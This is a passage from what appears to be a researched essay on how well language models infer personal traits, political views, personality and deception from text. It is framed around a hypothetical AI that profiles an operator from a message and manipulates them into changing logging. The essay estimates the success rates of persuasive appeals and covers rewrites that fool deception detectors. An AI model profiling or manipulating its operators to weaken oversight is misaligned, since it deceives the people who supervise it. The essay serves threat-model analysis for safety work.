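On texts with clues, GPT-4 identified sex 98% of the time and age 78% of the time. On ordinary short texts, models scored about 75% to 85% on sex and did poorly on age. Models have improved a great deal since, but the results published in 2026 don't show that the difference between the two kinds of text has disappeared.

Staab and colleagues kept their Reddit data private, so later researchers have mostly used SynthPAI, a set of comments that language models wrote as invented people. AIMS's *SynthPAI* page, part of a Stanford collection of AI tests, lists 294 profiles, 7,823 comments and results for 18 models, and does not count the test as saturated. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of using GPT-4o on SynthPAI. Staab and colleagues' simple prompt scored 88.7%, a more elaborate system of AI agents scored 88.3%, and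 the paper's own method, which first turns a user's posts into a map of linked facts, scored 86.7%.

Those numbers are close to GPT-4's in 2023, and they have the same weakness. The 269 profiles in this comparison had labels for 700 facts, about a third of the possible total. The marking was also generous. When the correct answer was a city, naming the right country was enough, and an age range counted as correct if it contained the true age.

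GraphProfiler's other test used 208 real Reddit users who had displayed their age or sex beside their usernames. Khan and colleagues removed comments that stated either fact outright. GraphProfiler was right about age for 81% and about sex for 89%. The simple prompt did better, with 92% overall, although seven users' histories were too long for it. The average user had written 450 comments, so the result suggests that age can be inferred from a long record, even though it is often unclear from a single post.

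Conversations with chatbots are closer to what an operator writes. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) describes a test on chat histories from which the researchers had removed everything users said explicitly about themselves. Meta's Llama 3.3, a model from 2024, reached an F1 score of 0.86 on country, 0.76 on sex and 0.51 on age. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23. The model typically needed the first 5% of a user's messages to settle on the right country and sex, and 70% to settle on the right age.

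*SPARC* (Tsaprazlis, Yi and colleagues, 2026) used podcast transcripts, in which people mostly talk about something other than themselves. A model read about 200 words by one speaker and twenty remarks by another, and estimated how likely the two were to share a sex, an age group or an accent. The researchers set the threshold so that the model was equally likely to miss a real match or report a false one. When the two samples came from different episodes, GPT-5-mini was wrong about 27% of pairs on accent (North American or not), 38% on sex and 46% on age group, compared with 50% for random guessing.

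Judging pairs is harder than judging people, because one mistake spoils the comparison. If a reader classifies each speaker separately and is right with probability *p*, its verdict on a pair is right when both classifications are right or both are wrong:

Share of pairs correct = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

Getting 62% of pairs right on sex therefore corresponds to getting about 75% of individual speakers right, almost the same as GPT-4o's result on single Reddit posts. The same calculation gives about 84% for accent. The failure on age is harder to interpret because the age labels came from software that estimated each speaker's age from their voice. Human listeners who checked 50 recordings agreed with the software on only 64% of the age groups, compared with 98% on sex.

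The newest models in any of these tests appear in a case study by the independent researcher Brianne Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, which uses just three texts. A boy of 17, a woman of 28 and a man of 45 had each written a few lines for a college biology exam on whether they were happy. Lee chose these answers because they go against stereotype. The boy's is about as long as the operator's message about the failed run, and it is formal and full of qualifications. The man of 45 jokes about season tickets for ice hockey. Lee gave six models the three answers and the three descriptions, and asked them to match one to the other:

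| Model | Answers matched correctly | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% |

Random matching would get a third right. The best current models clearly detect something in these texts that GPT-4o, from 2024, misses. Adding one sentence saying that people adapt their style to their audience raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score to 84% and Claude Fable 5's to 100%. But most of the success depended on having the three descriptions to choose from. When Lee asked the models to estimate an age from the boy's answer, Gemini 3.1 Pro came within three years, or gave a range that included 17, in 33% of attempts. Claude Fable 5 did so in 26%, and the three weakest models never did.

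These percentages come from over a thousand sessions, but always with the same three writers. They measure how models handle a misleading text, not how often real texts mislead. One result is relevant to operators, because a system often knows their employer or team. Telling Claude Fable 5 that the answers came from a community-college biology final cut its accuracy from 94% to 69%. Lee suggests the model took the setting as evidence about the people in it. Background knowledge usually helps a reader, but it will mislead them about people who are unusual for their surroundings.

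Most of the other 2026 papers used GPT-4o, small models or models with open weights, so a broad test of the strongest systems on ordinary short texts could still show a large improvement. I expect a larger improvement on age than on sex, where four quite different tests have given results between 75% and 86%.

### Politics

In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Byunghwee Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell American Republicans from Democrats. The first group they studied was 3,511 users of Debate.org, a site for formal arguments, who had named their party on their profiles. The second was about 2,000 Reddit users, half from a conservative forum and half from a forum for Democrats, whose comments there were well received by other members. For the Reddit group, the researchers used only comments written outside those two forums.

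GPT-4o guessed the writer's party from each text and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. Each text was everything a user wrote in one Debate.org debate or one Reddit forum. The model's F1 score was 0.65 on Debate.org and 0.62 on Reddit, where 0.5 is chance. If the two groups are equal in size, guesses that are right 65% of the time provide about 0.07 of the 1 bit needed to identify the party with certainty.

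Scores varied widely around that average. GPT-4o scored about 0.5, no better than chance, on the texts where it was least confident, and above 0.8 on those where it was most confident. This confidence was much better calibrated than what Brianne Lee found for age, where stated confidence rose with accuracy in only one of the six models, and only slightly. The two results are compatible. Among thousands of ordinary texts, some contain obvious clues and others contain none, and a model can detect the difference. It is much harder for a model to detect that an obvious clue is misleading, as the clues in all three exam answers were.

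Combining a user's texts helped considerably. Using only texts on non-political subjects, GPT-4o reached 0.69 on Debate.org and 0.80 on Reddit. The best method was usually to take a vote among only the texts with the most confident predictions, which on Debate.org meant using about 30% of what a person had written. The gain was smaller than it would be if each text were independent evidence, because one person's texts repeat the same clues, including the misleading ones. The Reddit users had each written in about twenty forums, and a simple majority of twenty-one independent votes, each right 61% of the time, would be right in about 84% of cases.

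How well the model could infer a user's party depended heavily on the subject. On Debate.org, it scored 0.74 on arguments about religion and 0.75 on arguments about politics. It scored about 0.7 on science and health, and much lower on sport, music, fashion and films. The words that helped it included some that have become political by association, such as "Tesla", "boomer" and "Taylor Swift". Others, such as "abortion", were about equally common in both parties, so the model must have relied on how people used them.

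### Partisans and everybody else

Everyone in that study was a Republican or a Democrat, and had chosen to say so or to join in with like-minded people. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to people who signal their politics less. Committed partisans probably write in more recognisable ways than other people. A test with two answers also leaves out people with moderate or mixed views, so it doesn't measure the mistakes a reader would make about them.

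The second problem is that accuracy measured only on Democrats and Republicans drops when the group also includes people who are neither. Suppose that 1,000 people include 300 Democrats, 300 Republicans and 400 who are neither. A reader who is right about 80% of the partisans, but has to put everybody in one party or the other, gets 480 of the 1,000 people right, or 48%. It calls about 500 people Republican, and 240 of them are.

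According to *Party Prediction for Twitter* (2023), almost all earlier methods were tested on users who discuss politics, and some on politicians, who are the easiest to classify. One earlier study instead tested its method on about 42,000 users whose party registration was on record, with few other restrictions, and classified about 78% of them correctly. That is a respectable result, but the method used people's activity on the site rather than one short text.

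Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025), in *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, included moderates. They had survey answers from 1,384 people with accounts on X, formerly Twitter, and gave two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4o, only the usernames. The models looked up the profiles, with all the posts, pictures and self-descriptions they could find. Even so, they were least accurate on politics and most accurate on sex. o3 scored below 50% when choosing between liberal, moderate and conservative, and GPT-4o was significantly worse at recognising conservatives than the other two groups.

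Some of those errors may depend on where the line was drawn, because the researchers counted people who called themselves "somewhat" liberal or conservative as moderates. But a manipulator would face the same difficulty. Most operators are not activists, and an appeal aimed at a committed conservative could easily fail with someone who leans conservative on taxes but liberal on everything else.

### What writers think they give away

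People could leave out revealing remarks if they knew which ones they were. In *Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025), 240 Americans read short comments from SynthPAI and judged which of eight attributes an AI could infer from each. Each comment was meant to reveal exactly one. Participants identified it 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers. They did best on place of residence (67%) and worst on occupation (21%). Neither education nor experience with chatbots made a difference.

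The participants then learned the answer and tried to rewrite the comment so that an AI could no longer infer it. They succeeded in 28% of cases, while ChatGPT, with the same simple instructions, succeeded in 50%. Most people changed the wording but left the clue in. One comment mentioned the ghost of an executed monarch in Munich's Residenz. ChatGPT replaced the name with "a famous palace", but the ghost and the monarch could still identify the place. A participant changed it to a local ghost story about a man who was executed, and the AI could no longer infer the place.

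The poor results on occupation are partly due to the answer key. In one comment, the writer says that people respected them more at thirty for "driving them around", from which the reader is supposed to conclude that the writer is a taxi driver. Many people would reasonably think the writer had bought a car. The participants' failure to remove known clues is more worrying, because they had been told what to hide. An operator trying to keep a fact from an AI system has to think of every way the system could infer it, because missing one is enough to reveal it.

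### One decisive clue or many weak ones

Inferring where someone lives often depends on a single clue. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a comment about traffic at the "Industrial Area roundabout", a mall that was crowded before Maghrib, the Muslim sunset prayer, and the price of karak, a spiced tea. The prayer and the tea suggest the Gulf, among other regions, and the Industrial Area is a district of Doha. Without such a clue, a reader has only dialect, which may separate North Americans from other English speakers but won't identify a city.

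Inferences about occupation, education and relationship status also tend to come from particular remarks, such as a mention of an MBA or of "my wife", but people repeat some of these remarks. Khan and colleagues deleted the posts that GraphProfiler had cited for a correct answer and ran it again. On SynthPAI, accuracy fell most for place of residence, place of birth, income and sex. It fell less for education and relationship status, probably because other posts contained the same information.

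A superhuman reader's knowledge would help with decisive clues. GPT-4 got 84% right on clues that human labellers had to look up with a search engine, and 78% on clues that needed more reasoning but no searching. Many people's messages may mention a local drink, a bus route or a piece of company slang that only a few thousand people would recognise. Readers' accuracy varies more on fainter clues. *Beyond the Name*, a 2026 study of résumés without names, reports that every model tested on the strongest hints identified the applicant's ethnic or cultural group without error. On the faintest hints, the models' success rates ranged from 9% to 69%, and they usually named a group instead of answering that they couldn't tell.

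One remark can reveal a writer's sex, but so can many small habits of wording and subject, which is why models do fairly well on set-topic essays and podcasts. Of the facts in these tests, age depends most on weak clues, and formal or playful writing can make a reader's estimate wrong by decades. A dated memory is the exception. The writer in Doha recalls getting home from school in 2010 to watch the opening of the Asian Games, which makes them about 28 to 33 in 2026. Politics is somewhere in between, since most texts on everyday subjects reveal almost nothing about it and a few reveal a good deal. An operator might send an AI system hundreds of messages about failed runs without revealing their party, then reveal it in one complaint about the price of charging a Tesla.

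## Comparisons with questionnaires: personality

Researchers nearly always test whether a model can infer personality by comparing its ratings with a questionnaire. People write or talk, often about something other than their own character. They also rate themselves on statements such as "is generally trusting" or "tends to be lazy", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Researchers average the answers for each of the Big Five traits, reversing the scale for statements like the one about laziness. The model rates the same people from their words alone, and the researchers correlate the two sets of scores.

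In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, Peters and Matz (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 infer people's personality traits from their Facebook status updates, without worked examples (zero-shot). The models' scores correlated with questionnaire scores at 0.29 on average, with a range of 0.22 to 0.33. Older programs had done about as well, but only after training on many users' posts and questionnaire answers. On several traits, the models' errors were smaller for women and younger people.

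Newer models did no better when Marengo, Montag and Settanni ran a similar test on 1,214 Italian Facebook users (*Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, 2025). GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro read two years of each person's activity, 94 entries on average, and rated each year ten times. When all the ratings were averaged, the correlations ranged from 0.13 for neuroticism to 0.23 for extraversion. These figures are somewhat conservative because the researchers removed the part of each correlation that came from age and sex, which a model can often tell from a profile.

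### Three thousand words of interview

People write Facebook posts partly to present themselves to friends. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) used recorded interviews with 555 American adults who had taken part in research on stressful events. One of them, a firefighter, described a slow morning with his sons, the first big fire after his promotion to lieutenant, and a baby he helped deliver before dawn. The transcripts averaged 2,955 words. In the same session, participants filled in the BFI-10, a questionnaire with two statements per trait, and 518 answered every statement.

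GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.3 and a small version of DeepSeek's R1 rated everyone. The highest correlation for a trait was 0.25, for GPT-4.1 mini's ratings of conscientiousness, and no model got above 0.15 on any other trait. When the models predicted answers to individual statements, the highest correlation was 0.27, for "tends to be lazy", perhaps because people say that they put things off. For "is outgoing, sociable", the correlations were slightly negative for all three models. Asking the models to reason step by step did not make their ratings more accurate.

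The results from short extracts were worse. When a model saw only the first 100 words of each interview, most correlations were below 0.06 and the one for extraversion was negative. With 1,000 words, they rose to 0.22 for agreeableness and 0.21 for conscientiousness, and including the rest of the interview did not improve them.

The ratings were nevertheless very repeatable. Zhu and colleagues had a model rate 50 people three times, shuffling the text each time, and agreement between runs was between 0.81 and 1.00 for every trait. Different models also tended to agree. The published version, *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025), put agreement between models at 0.54 to 0.76, depending on the trait. It also added GPT-5 mini, which left the highest correlation with questionnaire scores at 0.27. The two models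 that Marengo and colleagues tested correlated with each other at 0.58 to 0.83, several times more closely than with the questionnaire scores of the people they rated.

The models may agree because they rely on the same stereotypes, for instance that chatty people are extraverts. They also rated people more favorably than people rated themselves. On agreeableness and conscientiousness, about 100 people had rated themselves high, and the models put nearly 300 more than that in the high group. If a chatbot gives a user the same personality profile twice, that shows the chatbot is consistent but is very little evidence that the profile is right.

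### Diaries and streams of thought

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*. Their two samples included more than 160 people, according to the University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell*. One group said aloud whatever came into their heads, and the other kept short daily video diaries. Seven commercial models read the transcripts and predicted how each speaker would answer personality questions. The models' scores matched people's own scores about as closely as ratings from someone who knows them usually do, or more closely. The models also did as well as or better than programs built for the purpose. Averaging the scores from all seven models gave the closest match. The scores were also related to people's daily behaviour and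 mental health.

A companion study of the diarists gives more detail, though it measured psychological difficulties instead of the Big Five. Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, asked 108 people to spend about a minute each day describing the day's most significant event, including how they had behaved and felt. Entries averaged 120 words. Six models, among them GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, rated each entry for five kinds of difficulty. These included negative affectivity, which is closely related to neuroticism, and antagonism, which is roughly the opposite of agreeableness. Across people, the models' average ratings correlated with self-ratings at 0.42, ranging from 0.32 to 0.61.

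That is well above anything Zhu and colleagues got by prompting, but each person had recorded about 15 entries, or 1,800 words, and the self-ratings covered the same days as the diaries. When Ringwald and colleagues compared the models' estimates with scores from a questionnaire people had filled in once, at the start, the average correlation fell to 0.28, almost exactly what Peters and Matz found in 2023 with Facebook posts.

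A reader could infer much less from a single entry. The models' scores had a split-half reliability (the agreement between scores from two halves of a person's entries) of 0.70. If that figure describes the full set of 15 entries, one entry has a reliability of about 0.13, and its score would correlate at only about 0.15 with the person's usual level.

One entry does carry some information about how the writer felt that day. When the models rated someone as more troubled than usual, the person tended to report the same, with a correlation of 0.28. The message about the failed run, for example, is only weak evidence that its writer is an anxious person, but it is better evidence that the writer is dreading nine o'clock. A manipulator might find this information about the day more useful than a personality score.

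Models may also do better when they can follow up on people's answers. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (Matšenas, Lello and colleagues, 2026), 33 people each had 20 short chats with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers wrote the main question for each chat, for example about a recent mistake and how the person had handled it, and the model then followed up on the answer. Correlations between the resulting personality ratings and a 50-statement questionnaire ranged from 0.38 for agreeableness to 0.58 for extraversion. With so few people, a measured correlation of 0.42 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.67.

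| Study | Text per person | Correlation with self-ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Peters and Matz | Facebook updates | 0.29 on average |
| Marengo and colleagues | 94 Facebook entries | 0.13 to 0.23 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Interview of about 3,000 words | 0.25 at best |
| Ringwald and colleagues | 15 diary entries, 1,800 words | 0.42 on average (same days), 0.28 (one questionnaire) |
| Matšenas and colleagues | 20 short chats | 0.38 to 0.58 |

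### Why the results differ

The kind of text probably matters most. The firefighter talked mostly about what the interviewers asked, and any firefighter would have had a frightening fire to describe. The diarists chose their own event and were told to say how they behaved and felt, which is close to what people report on a personality questionnaire. An operator who asks somebody to check a configuration file is neither answering an interviewer's questions nor describing their own behavior and feelings.

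Short questionnaires lower the scores a little. In the interview sample, the reliability of the BFI-10 ranged from 0.43 for openness to 0.69 for conscientiousness, according to *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026). Correcting the best trait result for this unreliability, with the square-root rule given earlier, raises it only from 0.25 to 0.30. Marengo and colleagues made the same correction to their figures, and the highest corrected figure was 0.31.

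The way Zhu and colleagues prepared the text looks more damaging, but it can't be the main explanation. For the 2025 tests they removed punctuation and common words, using a standard software list that includes "I" and "not", so "I am not lazy" would have reached the model as "lazy". In the 2026 paper they gave GPT-5 mini the transcripts in conversational form, with the interviewer's questions left in, and its best correlation was only 0.16.

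The effect of model strength is harder to judge. The models in the interview tests were small or fairly old, so those figures alone don't show an upper limit. Yet GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were among the leading models of 2024, scored lower on Facebook data than GPT-4 had. The best results come from stronger models reading more revealing text, so it is hard to separate the effect of the model from that of the text. All the named models date from 2025 or earlier. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* compared models directly on a large sample of answers to open-ended questions. Scores agreed more closely with self-reports when the model was more sophisticated and when the researchers had customised it more, and zero-shot scoring did worst.

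Customisation also made a large difference in the interview data. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, training it further on about 414 of the transcripts and the matching questionnaire scores. On the other 104 people, the better of two training runs reached a correlation of 0.72 for conscientiousness and 0.63 for agreeableness, but openness stayed slightly below zero. By the formula given earlier, a correlation of 0.72 corresponds to about half a bit of information, compared with a twentieth of a bit for the best prompted result. If this result is taken at face value, the transcripts held about ten times as much information about conscientiousness as the prompted models had extracted.

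There are reasons to doubt this result. The sample combined five groups: 254 people recruited after injuries or other traumatic events, 103 firefighters, 84 first-year students, 61 patients with multiple sclerosis and 53 other adults. The groups answered different questions, so a trained model could easily learn to tell them apart. If their average scores also differed, the model could do well by identifying each person's group, without learning how people within a group differ. A simpler method predicted conscientiousness at 0.58 after learning from only 82 people and did worse with 414, as one might expect if it was detecting something as coarse as group membership.

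The questionnaire scores are also odd. People in the sample averaged 2.63 on agreeableness and 2.74 on conscientiousness, both below the midpoint of 3, so on average they slightly disagreed with favourable descriptions of themselves. Extraversion is usually among the easiest traits to read, but prompted models did worse than chance on it here. Stress may have changed how these people saw themselves. An error in scoring the reversed statements for some groups would also fit the pattern, and would make prompted models look worse and trained ones better than they are. Nothing in the papers shows that this error happened, but results within each group would help to show whether it did.

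Matšenas and colleagues cite a lower figure from a much larger data set. A program trained on more than 3 million job-interview transcripts produced scores that correlated with applicants' questionnaires at 0.37 on average. Together with the diary results, this suggests that good readers currently reach a correlation of about 0.4 from a page or more of personal talk, and much less from a single short message.

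### How well people do it

Wright and colleagues used agreement between people and those who know them as a benchmark. Ringwald and colleagues cite meta-analyses (pooled results from many earlier studies) in which this agreement was 0.43 to 0.45 for psychological difficulties. They conclude that a model reading brief diaries did about as well as close friends, relatives and skilled clinicians.

The university's announcement goes further and suggests that AI may understand you better than your family does, though it acknowledges lower down that the study did not test the models against friends or relatives. The comparison uses averages from other research and is somewhat unfair to the friends, who rated a person's general character from memory, whereas the models had diaries from the same days people were rating themselves. The models' 0.28 against the one-off questionnaire is well below what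 friends achieve.

People also vary widely in how accurately they judge personality. Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell (2015) found that spouses' ratings on the Big Five correlated with self-reports at 0.58, friends' at 0.45 and work colleagues' at 0.27. A model with a correlation of 0.28 therefore predicts people's self-ratings about as well as their colleagues do. Strangers who have only a text to judge from generally do worse than friends, and they are most accurate on easily observed traits. Marengo and colleagues report a similar pattern for models, which were most accurate on extraversion and openness.

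This comparison is useful for the threat model because organisations already let operators work beside colleagues who know them this well, and some of those colleagues are manipulative. An AI might be able to read more people at once and use what it learns more patiently, but a correlation of 0.3 would not give it unusual insight into any one person.

### When the questionnaire is wrong

A rude man may believe he is just being honest and rate himself as highly agreeable. A perceptive reader would rate him lower, and the study would count this as the reader's mistake. The low correlations might therefore be partly due to people misjudging themselves.

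Errors in self-reports can't explain all the disagreement between models and self-reports. If a model judged everyone's character perfectly and still correlated with self-reports at only 0.27, then self-reports would correlate with the truth at only 0.27. But friends' ratings correlate with self-reports at about 0.45, which would then be possible only if friends shared people's illusions about themselves. That may sometimes happen, since people tell their friends flattering stories, but it is implausible as a general explanation.

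The better test compares the models' ratings with something other than self-report. Ringwald and colleagues had trainee psychologists interview the diarists. The models' ratings of negative affectivity correlated with the interviewers' at 0.54, which suggests that the ratings reflected more than people's opinions of themselves. For disinhibition, or poor impulse control, the correlation was 0.32.

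Neither the models' ratings of anankastia, a rigid and perfectionist style, nor the diarists' own daily ratings matched the interviewers' assessments. But the models' ratings correlated at 0.30 with the anxiety, depression and related symptoms that the interviewers found, whereas the self-ratings were unrelated to anything in the interviews. In this one respect, the models' ratings seem to have captured something that the self-ratings did not.

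Antagonism showed the opposite pattern. People whom the models rated as antagonistic were, on other measures, less narcissistic and impulsive than people who rated themselves as antagonistic. Ringwald and colleagues suggest that people don't volunteer such behaviour when they talk about their day, but will admit to it when asked. This limits any reader, including a superhuman one. A manipulator might most like to find an operator who is willing to cut corners or bear a grudge, but people tend to keep such traits out of what they write, especially at work.

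A model assesses people better than they assess themselves only if it predicts what they do, or how their friends see them, more accurately than their own questionnaire answers do, so a good correlation with behaviour isn't enough. According to the Michigan announcement, whether models can outpredict people's own answers on major outcomes such as health and career success is an open question.

### Why chatbot profiles seem so accurate

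Many people have asked a chatbot to describe their personality and been astonished by the answer. In 1948 the psychologist Bertram Forer gave his students a personality test, then gave them all the same description, compiled largely from an astrology book, as if it were their individual result. It told them, among other things, that they were critical of themselves, had unused abilities, and were sometimes sociable and sometimes reserved. The students rated its accuracy at 4.3 out of 5 on average.

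A vague personality description feels accurate to almost anyone, because readers supply examples from their own lives and overlook what doesn't fit. Psychologists call this the Barnum effect. It is strongest when the description is favourable and people believe it is specifically about them, and a chatbot's profile usually meets both conditions. The chatbot can also repeat what the user has told it in slightly grander language. For example, a user who has complained about three missed deadlines may be impressed when the chatbot says they hold themselves to high standards.

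The experiment by Matšenas and colleagues shows that such ratings are weak evidence of accuracy. Participants saw their scores from the chats and from the questionnaire, and on every trait they gave both an average accuracy rating of 4 out of 5. Yet the two sets of scores correlated only moderately, and their averages differed significantly on agreeableness and extraversion. When two profiles disagree, at least one is wrong, but participants showed no general preference for either. Those who rated one profile as accurate also tended to rate the other as accurate, so the ratings partly measured each person's general tendency to approve.

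A fairer test would show each user several profiles and ask them to pick out their own. With four profiles, a user guessing at random would be right a quarter of the time. The chatbot would have to leave facts such as the user's job out of the profiles, or the test would measure whether people remember what they typed.

An operator who believes that an AI understands them might trust it more and so be easier to manipulate, even if the belief is mistaken. The AI could produce that belief with flattering statements that would fit anyone.

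### One operator's agreeableness

Suppose that an AI reads the message about the failed run, notices the "please" and the "cheers", and rates its writer as more agreeable than 84% of people, which is one standard deviation above average on a bell curve. Suppose also that the AI's ratings correlate at 0.3 with questionnaire scores. This is a generous assumption for agreeableness, since Marengo and colleagues found a correlation of 0.14 using two years of Facebook activity.

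The best estimate of the writer's agreeableness is the rating's distance from the average multiplied by the correlation, which gives 0.3 standard deviations above average. The writer is therefore probably more agreeable than about 62% of people, not 84%. But there is a two-in-three chance that the writer falls between the 26th and 90th percentiles, a range that includes both rather prickly and very obliging people.

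The same rating means different things at different correlations:

| Correlation | Chance that the writer is above average | Chance that the writer is in the top 16% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no information) | 50% | 16% |
| 0.06 (most traits fell below this with 100 words of interview) | 52% | 17% |
| 0.15 (estimate for one diary entry) | 56% | 19% |
| 0.3 | 62% | 23% |
| 0.42 (15 diary entries) | 68% | 26% |

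The AI could try to get the logging changed by saying that the change would help a colleague or that it would save the writer trouble. If the first appeal worked on 30% of people with above-average agreeableness and 20% of the rest, and the second worked on 20% and 30% respectively, an AI that knew nothing about the writer would succeed 25% of the time with either one. At a correlation of 0.3, it would choose the appeal to helpfulness and succeed 26% of the time. Even a superhuman reader that knew the writer's agreeableness perfectly would succeed at most 30% of the time, only five percentage points more than an AI that knew nothing.

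## Experiments where the truth is known: lies, intentions and tests

Researchers who study intent can avoid the errors of questionnaires by setting the intent themselves. They ask some people to lie and others to be honest, or they write a test, and then see whether a reader can recognize the lies or the test.

Intent is still harder to infer than age. It may last for only one message, so older messages provide little evidence of it. Writers who hide their intent also choose words for their effect on the reader. For example, a tester who wants to see whether a model will tamper with logging tries to sound like an engineer who is nervous about compliance.

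### How well people detect lies

*Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges, who tried to tell lies from truths without training or special aids. The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, because they leaned towards believing people. If half of all statements were lies, such a judge would gain about 0.005 bits per statement, when knowing for certain whether it was a lie would take 1 bit.

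People might be poor at detecting lies because they look for the wrong signs, or because there are few signs to find. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) compared these explanations and mostly favoured the second. People's judgments largely follow cues that do differ between liars and honest people, but the differences are small. A more intelligent judge would therefore gain little from judging any single cue better. Combining many cues should help more, though by one estimate the best accuracy this can achieve is about 68%.

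### Language models as judges

Language models that read a statement and judge whether it is honest do about as well as people. Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, gave 700 statements from five earlier studies to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Each model judged every statement seven times, each time guided by the main ideas of a different theory of lying, and then repeated the seven judgments with passages from the research literature added. The models were right 54.6% of the time, and adding the passages did not change their accuracy. Since 416 of the 700 statements were honest, calling every statement honest would have been right 59% of the time.

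The results depended heavily on the material and the theory, as two of the seven theories show. One is that honest accounts contain more details and complications, and the other is that most people are honest most of the time.

| Statements | Share honest | Accuracy with the "details" theory | Accuracy with the "mostly honest" theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | 50% | 71% | 52% |
| Opinions about friends | 50% | 52% | 51% |
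| Court testimony | 50% | 56% | 59% |
| Students denying that they cheated | 84% | 51% | 74% |
| The same kind of denial, with the interviewer's questions | 93% | 70% | 69% |

The "mostly honest" theory produced the 74% by giving the models a better estimate of the base rate of honesty. With that theory, they classified 85% of the honest denials and 83% of the dishonest ones as truthful, so they could barely tell the two apart. Across all seven theories, the share of statements they classified as truthful ranged from 32% to 88%, while accuracy stayed between 51% and 59%.

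Programs trained on labelled lies and truths are more accurate than human judges. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026) pooled results from 3,653 such programs in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* and found an average accuracy of 74.4% when lies and truths were equally common. That accuracy gives about 0.18 bits of information per statement, far more than a human judge gains.

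Much of this success may come from how researchers collected the statements. A quarter of the reports that Loconte and colleagues reviewed used the same set of hotel reviews, with genuine ones from TripAdvisor and fakes written by paid crowd workers. A program can do well on these by learning how the two groups write. Only 12% of the reports used statements whose truth the researchers could fully verify.

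Accuracy also fell by about five percentage points on average when programs were tested on a different data set, and some programs trained on dishonest opinions did no better than chance on dishonest statements of intent. When 90% of the statements were of one kind, the programs' average accuracy was 83.6%, lower than the 90% they would have reached by always guessing that kind.

Loconte and colleagues suggest that accuracy has a ceiling of 70% to 75%, because trained people who code statements by hand reach about the same level, and large language models did slightly worse than much simpler programs. The evidence for this ceiling is limited, because an average over hotel reviews, trials and friendships can't show how much information any one kind of text contains. The literature search also ended in March 2025, and most of the large language models were given instructions about lies but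 not trained to detect them.

### Sincere and insincere versions of the same claim

A reader who knows many facts can catch a liar whose claims are false. Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, removed this advantage. They asked people to argue in German or English for a claim, for example that watermelon seeds cause indigestion, and recorded whether each writer believed it. They counted writers as deceptive only if they argued for a claim they didn't believe, whether or not it was true.

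On these arguments, the best F1 scores ranged from 0.53 to 0.57, apart from one higher score that came mostly from calling everything deceptive. GPT-4o and a large Llama model did no better than smaller ones. In explaining their mistakes, the models tended to treat factual correctness or expressions of personal opinion as signs of honesty. They had evidently been relying on whether a claim was true, which is a poor guide to whether the writer believes it. The writers also had little to lose, and people under pressure may reveal more.

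An operator who misleads an AI will probably say mostly true things. For example, the operator might accurately describe a failed run and the importance of its logs, but invent a nine o'clock deadline. *When lies are mostly truthful* (2025) reports tests of lie detection on largely honest accounts in which people had embedded lies. The most accurate model, a version of Llama 3 trained for the task, was right 64% of the time. A lie-detection model with no training on these statements was right 56% of the time.

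### Writers who try to fool the reader

In most of these experiments, the liars did not know which cues the detector used. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) tested whether writers could fool a detector when they could see its results. They trained a small language model on about 4,500 personal stories, some remembered and some invented, and it classified 78% of new stories correctly. They then chose stories that it had classified correctly and confidently, and asked people and Llama 3.3 to rewrite them so that the classification changed but the meaning did not. One of the stories, about a breakfast of waffles with a niece, is roughly 120 words long. The rewriters had up to ten attempts and saw the model's classification after each one.

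| Who rewrote the story | Invented stories that passed as true | True stories that passed as invented |
|---|---|---|
| People | 53% | 52% |
| Llama 3.3 | 91% | 4% |

The detector's AUC also fell, from 0.86 on the original stories to 0.59 on those that people had rewritten. AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen truth, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

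Operators don't usually see what an AI has inferred about them, so they would find it harder to adjust their wording in this way. The rewriters also had to fool only one small detector, and a stronger reader might use cues that they left unchanged. But Llama 3.3 got 54% of the invented stories past the detector on its first attempt, before it had any feedback. When Pfründer and colleagues asked it only to paraphrase, with no mention of lying, 35% still got through. Some of those would probably have got through after any small change, because the researchers had picked stories on which the detector was unusually confident. Even so, an operator who asks a chatbot to tidy up a message may remove signs of dishonesty without meaning to.

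### Is this a test?

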